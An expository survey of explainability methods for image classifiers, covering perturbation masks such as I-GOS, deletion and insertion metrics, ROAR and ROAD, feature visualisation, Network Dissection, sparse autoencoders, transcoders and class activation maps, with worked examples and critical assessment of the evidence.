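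f_c(I₀ ⊙ M + Ĩ₀ ⊙ (1 − M)) + λ₁‖1 − M‖₁ + λ₂ TV(M)

with every mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves a pixel as it is in the photograph I₀, and 0 replaces it with the same pixel from Ĩ₀, a heavily blurred copy. The function f_c gives the score of class c for the resulting image, usually before conversion to a probability. The λ₁ term charges for the total amount of blur, since otherwise the search could simply blur everything. TV stands for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values, and this term favours compact regions over scattered dots.

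Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly moves the mask in the direction that lowers this total fastest, so it can get stuck. For example, suppose one mask value controls the visibility of the dog's head, and the husky score is 8 at full visibility, falls to 6 at 60%, rises to 6.5 at 40% and then drops to 0. Gradient descent stops at 60%, because a small step either way raises the score.

But the location of a very low score is already known, because the fully blurred image has almost no evidence of a husky. I-GOS uses this knowledge by averaging gradients along the path from the current mask to full blur, as integrated gradients does between a baseline and a photograph:

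(1/S) Σ_s ∂f_c(Φ((s/S)M))/∂M

where Φ(M) is the partly blurred image for mask M, and s runs from 1 to S, usually 20. In the example, the average still leads past the small rise towards the drop. Qi and colleagues apply it only to the class score. The size and smoothness penalties keep their ordinary gradients and stop the mask from sliding all the way to full blur. At each step the program tries a large move and shrinks it until the total falls enough.

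The search usually takes 10 to 20 steps, whereas ordinary descent can take hundreds. On one graphics card, a full-resolution ResNet-50 map took about 6 seconds with I-GOS, 17 with the older mask search and 62 with RISE. Qi and colleagues could not prove that I-GOS converges, and it sometimes stopped at a local optimum. Khorram and colleagues later noted that averaging the gradients minimises the average score of several masks, which differs from the objective above. Still, I-GOS reached lower totals than the older search at all three penalty settings that Qi and colleagues compared on 28-by-28 maps.

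The AAAI conference version of the paper, by Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), illustrates the result with a photograph of a Pomeranian. The network VGG19 classified it correctly with a probability of 100%. Blurring the 3.4% of pixels that I-GOS ranked highest reduced the probability to 4.8%. When the photograph was fully blurred, revealing the top 2.3% of pixels raised the probability to 82.9%.

These are average scores for ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, including those for iGOS++, a successor from the same group:

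| Method | Map size | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 224 × 224 | 0.0907 | 0.2921 |
| RISE | 224 × 224 | 0.1196 | 0.5637 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 224 × 224 | 0.0468 | 0.4962 |
| I-GOS | 224 × 224 | 0.0420 | 0.5846 |
| iGOS++ | 224 × 224 | 0.0328 | 0.7261 |
| Grad-CAM | 7 × 7 | 0.1675 | 0.6521 |
| I-GOS | 7 × 7 | 0.1607 | 0.6632 |
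| iGOS++ | 7 × 7 | 0.1810 | 0.7332 |

In 2019, I-GOS outperformed the methods it was compared with at every resolution, but the comparison favoured it. Its search minimises something close to the deletion score, and the test removed pixels with the same kind of blur as the search, whereas RISE builds its maps by turning pixels black. I-GOS does not optimise for insertion, and its lead there over both RISE and Grad-CAM was small.

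An experiment on VGG19 shows why the deletion score is weak evidence by itself. When Qi and colleagues left out the smoothness penalty, the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.0336 to 0.0308, but the insertion score fell from 0.5246 to 0.3712. Scattered blurred dots can disrupt a prediction without marking what the network relied on. I-GOS also tended to fail when the network gave the class a probability below 0.01 or misclassified the image, although mistakes are often what people most want to explain.

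### iGOS++ and TorchRay

Blurring a few points along a tiger beetle's long, thin legs is enough to stop a network from recognising it, so I-GOS marks those points and misses most of the legs. To prevent this, Khorram and colleagues optimise one mask for deletion and another for insertion, and require the two masks multiplied together to do well on both. They also change the smoothness penalty so that the mask varies less within areas of similar colour. With these changes, the network recognised the beetle with 99.2% confidence when 6% of the pixels were visible.

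Insertion scores rose at every resolution, as expected now that the method optimises for them. iGOS++ had a worse deletion score than I-GOS on the 7-by-7 maps for ResNet-50 and a marginally worse one on full-resolution maps for VGG19, although Khorram and colleagues describe it as superior at all resolutions.

Khorram and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from a network that classified chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. In some images, the heatmap marked a letter "R" printed on the film. They tested the effect of the printed text separately, using X-rays that the network classified as normal when heavily blurred. Restoring only the text changed the classification to COVID-19, even for patients with pneumonia. They then removed the characters from the whole dataset and trained a new network, which detected 94.49% of the COVID-19 cases in the validation set, up from 91.85%. The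 text test is good evidence that the original network used the letters because it does not depend on the heatmap, although a sharp letter on a blurred chest is also an unusual image.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi addressed another weakness of mask searches, the need to balance the size penalty against the class score. Their method, extremal perturbations, fixes the mask's area in advance and searches for the region of that size with the greatest effect on the score. They presented it at ICCV 2019 with TorchRay, a code library for heatmap methods.

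### Missing evidence or a damaged picture

All these methods and scores depend on the network's output for images with grey, black or blurred regions. The network was not trained on such images, so the class score may fall because the picture is damaged, even if the region held no evidence for the class. Vision transformers reduce the problem somewhat because they can run without the tokens of the hidden patches.

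In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on images with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was evidently still there, but the original network could not use it because the images were too unlike those it was trained on.

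ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", evaluates heatmap methods. For every training and test image, it ranks the pixels with a heatmap method and replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. It then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the heatmap method. The researchers tested 18 methods on ImageNet and on sets of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each setting. They compared the results with those from a random ranking and an edge detector.

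Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random, even though they make similar calculations on the same noisy copies: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

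A test with artificial data supports retraining. Only four of 16 inputs were informative, and Hooker and colleagues removed the uninformative ones first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until 75% of the inputs were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

However, ROAR never tests the network that the heatmap explains. If the husky photographs also show the dogs' bodies, a new network trained without heads or snow can learn to recognise the bodies. Its accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives a low score to a heatmap that described the original network correctly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained model is different and that redundant inputs can keep accuracy high after informative pixels are removed, but argued that a drop in accuracy still indicates that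 the removed pixels were informative. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than it measures the behaviour of a particular model.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three runs each, which requires 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, as Kim and colleagues did for Rectified Gradient.

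*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces ROAD, short for "remove and debias", which avoids the retraining that ROAR requires. It uses a less conspicuous fill, noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. A grey hole in the shape of a dog still shows that the image contained a dog, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the hole. With the new fill, rankings of heatmap methods hardly depended on retraining. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. This agreement justifies skipping the retraining if one already accepts ROAR, but two procedures can also agree because they share a bias.

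ROAR and ROAD both seem to favour blurry heatmaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which appeared at a 2026 workshop on the internal computations of neural networks, reports that this bias is persistent. The earlier *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a heatmap method that did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, both of which produce smooth maps. Smoothing the method's own maps closed the gap. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing a whole block destroys more of it than removing scattered pixels, and a blurry map can therefore score better without being more faithful.

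### Changing the image into a realistic other one

Researchers can also replace part of an image with other realistic content instead of covering it with a grey square. The resulting counterfactual image differs from the original in a chosen respect, such as showing the same husky on a lawn. If the class score changes, the change cannot be an effect of the grey square itself.

A realistic change to one factor in an image usually involves changes to others. Making a face older, for example, should probably also turn the hair grey. At an ICCV workshop in 2019, Parafita and Vitrià proposed a causal attribution method that accounts for these links with a causal model of how the factors in an image affect one another. medXGAN, from a CVPR workshop in 2022, applies image generation to medical classifiers. It separates a patient's anatomy from the signs of disease, so a user can vary the disease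 without changing the anatomy.

*GANMEX* combines counterfactual images with heatmaps. To explain why a network chose "husky" over "wolf", GANMEX generates a wolf version of the photograph and uses it as the baseline instead of a black image. In a version of ROAR for pairs of classes, these baselines did better than a baseline of zeros, and covering regions with the generated content gave the best result.

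This approach avoids damaged images but depends on the generator. If most wolves in the generator's training data stood in forests, it may remove the snow when it changes the husky into a wolf, and the fall in score will not show which change mattered.

### What to put in place of the pixels in 2025 and 2026

Deletion and insertion scores are still widely used, according to *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains a model to produce heatmaps that do well on them. But research groups compute the scores differently, so numbers from different papers are often not comparable. *Learn to Rank* describes insertion onto a blank image, Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred one, and Qi and colleagues used a stronger blur for both scores.

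In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 heatmap methods on ResNet-50 and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that this happens in a linear model, where the output is a sum of the pixels x_i weighted by w_i. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by w_i x_i, which is what gradient × input measures, so that method gives the best deletion order. If random noise is added to the pixel instead, the change depends only on w_i, and the plain gradient gives the best order.

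Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, so methods score well mostly by making the picture look normal again in a few steps. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

Filling the covered region with a generative model fails on the husky in the snow. If the network relies on snow, the generator replaces the snow with more snow and the evidence remains. If the dog is covered instead, the generator fills that region with snow too. Picard and colleagues therefore recommend a fill that depends on the network but not on the photograph. They search for an image that sets every input to the network's last layer to zero, which leaves only the constants b_c in the class scores. By their measures, this fill removes more information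 than the usual ones and stays closer to the training data. However, the measures favour it by design, because they use the fall in class scores to estimate how much information was removed.

There is no agreed standard fill. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for reporting results, also cautions that the deletion and insertion curves both depend on the fill. For now, it is sensible to name the fill, report deletion and insertion together, and repeat the comparison with several fills. If the ranking of the methods changes with the fill, the comparison does not establish which method is best.

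Even a stable score measures only the network's output. A network could reach the same class from a few revealed pixels as from the whole photograph, but compute it differently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore examines the hidden computation behind the score after optimising heatmaps directly for insertion.

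## What individual filters and units respond to, 2019 onwards

A heatmap compresses everything a network computes about the husky photograph into one picture. Researchers can also examine individual parts of the network. This is easiest in ResNet-50's first layer, where they can display each filter's weights as a tiny colour picture. Most of these pictures show stripes at various angles or blobs of colour.

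Displaying the weights as images stops being useful one block further up, where a 3 by 3 filter takes 64 feature maps as input instead of three colours. There is no natural way to draw 64 channels, so for deeper layers researchers show what activates a unit instead of its weights.

### Real and synthetic images

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run the network on a large collection of photographs, record the unit's response to each one and keep those with the strongest responses. Suppose a unit's top nine photographs all show huskies in snow. The unit may respond to fur, pointed ears or snow, but the photographs don't show which, because all three appear in each one.

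Activation maximisation avoids this problem by making an image from scratch. It searches for the image x that maximises

a_k(x) − λR(x)

Here a_k(x) is the response of unit k, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural-looking images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from random noise. At each step the program computes the gradient of this total with respect to the pixels and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the total. The network's weights stay fixed.

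For a unit with two inputs, a response of 2x₁ − x₂ and a penalty of half the squared length of x, the gradient of the response minus the penalty is (2 − x₁, −1 − x₂). Starting at (0, 0) and moving half the gradient each time, the search passes through (1, −0.5), (1.5, −0.75) and (1.75, −0.875) as it approaches (2, −1), the unit's weights. The synthetic image for a first-layer filter is therefore the same picture as the printed filter, and the method also produces images for units whose weights can't be drawn.

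In a deep network, an unpenalised search for an image that strongly excites a unit usually finds one that looks like static to a person. The usual remedies are to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that the search strengthens only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes. The best-known version, by Olah and colleagues in 2017, produces pictures of eyes, wheels and feathers.

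Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) collect the objections to feature visualizations in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. People designed techniques to make these images readable, so their readability comes partly from those techniques rather than from the network. The images also show only the patterns that produce the strongest responses, so a pattern that produces 70% of the maximum response may never appear in them.

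### Naming units automatically

A person still has to look at both kinds of picture and name what they show, such as a dog. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the viewer with Broden, a labelled dataset that merges five existing image collections. Its labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but those for scenes and textures apply to whole images.

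The method treats every unit as if its job were to outline a concept. It first finds the threshold that the unit's response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled image and marks the area above the threshold, M_k(x). It then compares this area with L_c(x), the pixels labelled with concept c:

IoU_k,c = Σ|M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ|M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

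The sums run over the images, and IoU stands for intersection over union. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is named after the one with the highest score.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels across the dataset. People have labelled 3,000 pixels as dog and 5,000 as snow. Of the unit's pixels, 400 fall on dogs and 500 on snow.

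| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3,000 | 400 | 3,600 | 0.111 |
| Snow | 5,000 | 500 | 5,500 | 0.091 |

The method labels this unit a dog detector, even though more of its marked area lies on snow, because the score is higher for the rarer concept. A unit marks about 0.5% of the dataset, so its score for a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels can never reach the 0.04 threshold, however well the unit tracks that colour. A unit can also pass the threshold without closely matching a concept. For example, Bau and colleagues illustrate house detectors with a ResNet-152 unit that scores 0.142.

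Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, checked the automatic names for units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise places. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the fifth and last convolutional layer, against 91% of names written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic names come only from the Broden dataset, which has few words for the simple patterns that units in early layers respond to.

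Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units with concepts, since earlier work had found that random combinations of units were just as interpretable as the units themselves. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which turns each unit into a mixture of all 256. A later layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated network gives the same answers. However, the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned many concepts with individual units, although the network could have been just as accurate without this alignment.

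### Actions, clusters and circuits at the 2019 workshops

The names given to units depend on the dictionary of concepts, and Broden had no labels for actions. *Identifying Interpretable Action Concepts in Deep Networks* (Ramakrishnan, Monfort and colleagues, 2019), a four-page CVPR workshop paper, added action labels to Broden to analyse networks that classify videos. *What Have We Learned from Deep Representations for Action Recognition?* (Feichtenhofer et al., 2018) had already studied the features of video networks and found that later layers are less sensitive to details such as the speed of a movement.

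In a larger version of the action study, crowd workers marked the regions most important for recognising an action in 67,468 video frames covering 549 actions. For a ResNet-50 trained on videos, the original Broden labels matched 1,351 of the 2,048 units in the final block, and adding action labels raised the number to 2,023. One unit's label changed from "bubbly" to "surfing". Units labelled "crawling" were associated with babies, who appear in most of the crawling videos.

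The increase is less impressive than it looks because each unit takes its best-scoring label, so adding hundreds of labels will almost always raise the count. Some of the new matches may be due to chance, and scoring the units against the same number of meaningless regions would show how many. The surfing unit also remains ambiguous because it may respond to foam, which would make both names partly right.

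Another experiment in the larger study gives firmer evidence. The researchers switched on a unit named "highway" and set all the others to zero. The five highest-scoring actions were hitchhiking, towing, swerving, riding and driving. Because the last layer adds up weighted inputs, these are the classes with the largest weights for that unit. They show how the network uses the unit, whether or not "highway" is the right name for it.

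Lee and Ul Islam (2019), in *Interpretation of Deep CNN Recognition with Filter Space Clustering*, grouped responses across all filters instead of naming each filter separately. Their network classified three-dimensional shapes from ModelNet10, whose ten classes include beds, chairs and bathtubs. At every position in a layer, the responses of all the filters form a vector. They grouped these vectors with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the middle of its group. They used between 20 and 60 groups for most layers and ten for the last. They also attached a second network that runs in the opposite direction, reconstructing the shape from the first network's responses or from its class probabilities.

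When the classifier mistook one shape for another, the groups on the forward path still matched the correct class, while the groups on the reverse path matched the wrong one. The mean squared error between the input and its reconstruction was 19.2 when the reconstruction came from intermediate layers and 35.8 when it came from the wrong class probabilities. Lee and Ul Islam suggest that such a gap can reveal a mistake. But a network that has learned to draw beds from the probabilities for "bed" will draw something unlike a bathtub, whatever caused the error. They do not report the same figures for correctly classified shapes, so it is unclear how reliably the gap would separate right answers from wrong ones. In the abstract, they claim higher accuracy than conventional approaches, but the four-page paper includes no such comparison.

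David Bau's ICCV talk that autumn dealt with the role units play in classification, which is harder to establish than the concepts they match. A unit that outlines dogs well may contribute nothing to the husky score. Researchers can test this by turning the unit off and measuring which classes lose accuracy. A 2020 update of *Network Dissection* investigated this causal role.

Ludwig Schubert's talk covered activation atlases and circuits. To make an atlas, researchers collect a layer's response vectors from a huge number of image positions and arrange them on a plane so that similar vectors lie close together. They divide the plane into a grid, average the vectors in each cell and synthesise an image for each average. On the resulting map, fur may shade gradually into feathers, for example. The map shows common combinations of units, which pictures of single units don't show, but averaging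 hides rare combinations.

A circuit is a small group of units together with the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, the OpenAI researchers traced a car detector to units in the layer below. The detector's weights are positive for windows in the upper part of its view and for wheels in the lower part. If this explanation is right, an upside-down car should excite the unit less. The weights are exact, but the names "window" and "wheel" come from looking at pictures, so the explanation is reliable only if those pictures are.

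### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

Borowski and colleagues tested synthetic images made with Olah's method against a simple baseline of ImageNet photographs. In each trial, participants saw example images of one type, some that excite a particular feature map in InceptionV1 very strongly and some that excite it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite the feature map more, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

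In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% (±4 percentage points) of trials with synthetic examples and 92% (±2) with natural ones, where the margins are two standard errors. Without examples, people did little better than chance (50%). People were also more confident with natural images than with synthetic ones, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment with 23 people replicated the result, which held for both experts and laypeople. When participants saw only one strongly activating example instead of a full set, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for natural ones. Participants did slightly better on feature maps that researchers had picked as especially interpretable than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

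These numbers are close to an upper limit because Borowski and colleagues chose the two new photographs from the extremes of response, and most photographs fall in between.

Natural images may also make the task easier without explaining a unit better. Shown the top photographs for the husky unit, all of huskies in snow, a participant will correctly choose another husky in snow over a teapot, even without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or the snow. A fairer test of understanding would offer a husky on a lawn and a goat in the snow. Zimmermann and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2021, when they asked people which of two covered patches would change a unit's response more. Synthetic images helped, but no more than natural ones did. Synthesising images was supposed to be justified because they isolate the cause of a response, but that advantage did not appear in this test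 either.

Geirhos and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). The search for a synthetic image starts from noise and ends at something no camera would produce, so the network may process it quite differently from a photograph. They showed that someone could exploit this on purpose. In simplified form, the trick replaces the unit's response a(x) with

a′(x) = (1 − d(x)) a(x) + d(x) b(x)

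where d(x) is 0 for photographs and 1 for synthetic images, and b(x) is a response to any pattern the manipulator likes. On photographs, the altered unit behaves exactly as before. Activation maximisation starts among the synthetic images, finds b and produces a picture of the wrong thing.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that even unaltered networks process synthetic images very differently from natural ones on the way to the same unit. They proved that synthetic images can be relied on only for a very restricted class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. Synthetic images are a reasonable source of guesses about what a unit responds to, but those guesses need testing on photographs, preferably ones that vary the suspected feature and little else.

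### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some units respond strongly to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so even a perfect picture of such a unit would mislead. Researchers call these units polysemantic. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which different features share the same units because the network has to represent more features than a layer has dimensions.

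Imagine a layer with only four units, a, b, c and d, and six concepts to represent. The network can give each concept its own pair:

| Concept | Dog | Car | Spoon | Snow | Wheel | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | a, b | a, c | a, d | b, c | b, d | c, d |

If each concept raises both of its units to 1, a later unit can detect dogs by computing max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 for a dog and 0 for each of the other five concepts. But anyone who collects the top images for unit a will find dogs, cars and spoons, and will not know what to call the unit. A dog in the snow also causes false detections, because its responses of 1, 2, 1 and 0 set off the detectors for cars and wheels. Sharing units therefore works best when few concepts appear at the same time.

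In this layer, the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) represents "dog", and no single unit does. O'Mahony and colleagues looked for such directions in *Disentangling Neuron Representations With Concept Vectors*, a six-page paper that CVF lists for XAI4CV 2023. Other methods learn concept vectors from examples that a person supplies, but theirs starts from a polysemantic unit. It groups the images that most activate the unit by the responses of the whole layer. For unit a, the groups would be centred at (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and each centre serves as a concept vector.

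The resulting vectors reportedly encode coherent features that people can understand. But the user decides how finely to separate the groups, so the method does not establish how many meanings a unit has. A coherent group also suggests only that its images have something in common, not that later layers use that direction.

A year later, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues presented PURE (*The 3rd Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop*, CVF, 2024), which sorts the images by what caused the response. For each image that strongly excites a unit, PURE calculates how much every unit in the layer below contributed. The unit might respond to cat faces because of detectors for eyes and fur, and to car fronts because of detectors for headlights and metal. PURE groups the images by these contributions and treats each group, with its own circuit, as a separate virtual unit.

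Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on ResNets trained on ImageNet. They evaluated the groups with CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, and found that PURE separated the features better than grouping by activations, the idea behind O'Mahony's method. This result depends on how CLIP, itself a neural network, measures image similarity. PURE explains how a unit comes to respond to two things, but it reveals less about how the rest of the network uses an output that doesn't distinguish between them.

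### Sparse autoencoders

Splitting units one by one is slow, and it misses features that are spread thinly over many units. A sparse autoencoder looks for all of a layer's features at once. It is a small network that turns the layer's response vector a into a much longer vector z and then tries to rebuild a from it:

z = max(0, W_e a + b), â = W_d z

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. For the six-concept layer, z would have six entries. The encoder could learn the six detectors, such as max(0, a + b − 1) for dogs, and the decoder could learn the six pairs of units. A photograph of a dog would then activate one entry of z instead of two ambiguous units.

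Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, and by 2025 they were applying it widely to vision. Chatzoudis and colleagues cite a 2025 study of CLIP that used sparse features to analyse typographic attacks, in which written words in a picture mislead the network. Their own earlier work used such features to steer a model's predictions. Dreyer's tutorial at CVPR 2026 trained an autoencoder on CLIP's output vectors and let users search its features by text. Participants could check whether a feature associated with gender contributed to the label "nurse", and suppress it to see what changed.

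Suppressing a feature is a better test than looking at the images that activate it most, because suppression shows whether the network's output depends on the feature. Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the autoencoder's features are the ones the network uses. Two autoencoders trained on the same responses can produce different dictionaries, a problem that Archetypal SAE, a 2025 method, tries to reduce. Autoencoders also don't explain the part of the responses they fail to reconstruct, or how the network computes one layer's features from those of the layer before.

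### Cross-layer transcoders

Transcoders address that calculation. An autoencoder rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into a part of the network and predicts what comes out. Chatzoudis and colleagues applied a cross-layer version to CLIP's vision transformers, in a paper that was a spotlight at XAI4CV 2026. The parts they replaced are the small networks that process each token separately after attention, known as MLP blocks. Their transcoder predicts the output of the block in layer j from sparse features in that layer and all earlier ones:

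ŷ_j = Σ_i≤j z_i W^(i→j)

Each z_i holds the features of layer i, and W^(i→j) converts them into a contribution to layer j. Two of the three versions allow at most 128 active features per token in each layer.

The predictions were close. Averaged over layers, they accounted for between 85% and 95% of the variance in the real outputs, depending on the dataset, the model and the version. Chatzoudis and colleagues then ran CLIP with the predictions in place of the real outputs, so that errors in early layers passed on to later ones. This is the accuracy, in per cent, of the model with 32-pixel patches:

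| What the transcoder replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| Class token, all 12 layers | 61.74 | 43.36 | 80.86 |
| All tokens, last 5 layers | 62.08 | 43.10 | 80.44 |
| All tokens, all 12 layers | 51.12 | 39.12 | 68.90 |
| Same, with single-layer transcoders | 53.89 | 39.54 | 70.10 |

Replacing the blocks for the class token alone did not reduce accuracy. This was a mild test, because the model cuts a standard photograph into 49 patches, and the patch tokens still went through the original blocks and could pass information to the class token through attention. When the transcoder replaced the blocks for all tokens, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by more than 11 points. The errors evidently build up in the early processing of patches, where the network turns pixels into features. Simpler transcoders that use only one layer at a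 time did slightly better in the full replacement test, so the main reason to use the cross-layer version is what it can explain.

The method breaks down each output by source layer. Layer i's share is the component of its contribution in the direction of the whole output, divided by the output's length, so the shares add up to one. The layer itself had most of the share for patch tokens, while the shares for the class token were spread over many layers.

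To check these shares, Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the highest-ranked source from the prediction for the final block. On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 80.54% to 74.94%. Keeping only the top four of twelve sources left it at 80.56%. They conclude that the scores are faithful and the trends consistent, but the other datasets support this less clearly. On COCO, removing the top source lowered performance by only 0.28 points. On CIFAR-100, keeping the top four gave 59.96%, hardly better than the 59.68% after removing the top one, and below the 61.31% for the full set. They do not report results for removing a randomly chosen source, which would show how much of the effect comes from the ranking.

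The experiment also intervenes only on the transcoder's approximation of the final block and does not change the original network's earlier layers. Tokens carry information from layer to layer, so the same information about the husky may be available in layers 3 and 7, and a transcoder can make the same prediction while attributing it to either layer. The method does not cover attention, which Chatzoudis and colleagues leave to future work, along with identifying the visual concepts that the sparse features represent.

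## Class activation maps and how to weight them, 2020 and 2021

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps, too many to inspect individually when explaining why the network classified an image as a husky. A class activation map combines them into a single heatmap by taking a weighted sum, with weights specific to the class being explained. The network supplies the feature maps, so the methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

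### Weights from the network's last layer

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that some networks already contain suitable weights. In ResNet-50 they are the class weights w_k^c of the last layer, which multiply the averages of the feature maps:

s_c = b_c + Σ_k w_k^c (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

Here A^k_ij is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells, 49 in ResNet-50. The two sums can change places:

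s_c = b_c + (1/Z) Σ_ij M^c_ij, where M^c_ij = Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij

M^c is the class activation map. Its average over the 7-by-7 grid is exactly the class score minus the constant b_c, so the method involves no estimation at that resolution.

A hypothetical layer with three feature maps of four cells each illustrates the arithmetic. One cell covers the husky's head, another covers its body, and the other two cover snow.

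| | Head | Body | Snow | Snow | Average | Husky weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Map 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Map 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Class activation map | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6.25 | |

The weighted averages add up to 2.5 + 3 + 0.75 = 6.25, the same as the average of the bottom row. The head has the highest single value, but the two snow cells supply 12 of the 25 points.

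A program then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. The derivation does not justify this step, because each cell depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the square it covers.

Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG have several layers after the last feature maps. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with average pooling and a single linear layer and then retrain the networks. VGG's error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%.

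"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's maximum. In 37.1% of ImageNet test images, none of a modified GoogLeNet's top five guesses had both the right class and an accurate enough box. The error was 26.7% for a GoogLeNet trained on hand-drawn boxes, so the maps did well for a network trained without boxes. However, this test doesn't measure faithfulness, which is whether the maps show what the network used to classify the image.

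### Weights from averaged gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by taking the weights from gradients:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s_c/∂A^k_ij

The Grad-CAM heatmap is max(0, Σ_k α_k^c A^k), where A^k is feature map k and α_k^c is the gradient of the score for class c, averaged over the map's cells. Cells that count against the class become zero. In ResNet-50, raising any cell of map k by 1 raises the class score by w_k^c/49, where w_k^c is the original CAM weight. The averaged gradient is therefore also w_k^c/49, and Grad-CAM draws the same picture as CAM except for the negative values. In VGG, the gradients vary between cells and between photographs, and Grad-CAM keeps only their average over each map. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

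To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the falls in class score with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, so even Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with the test. Their experiment with a network that distinguished doctors from nurses is more convincing. The heatmaps marked faces and hairstyles, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Retraining the network with added images of female doctors and male nurses raised its accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82% to 90%, as one would expect if the first network had relied on gender.

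Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG16 assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked the right places. They count this as robustness, but it could also mean that the maps reveal little about why the network's prediction changed.

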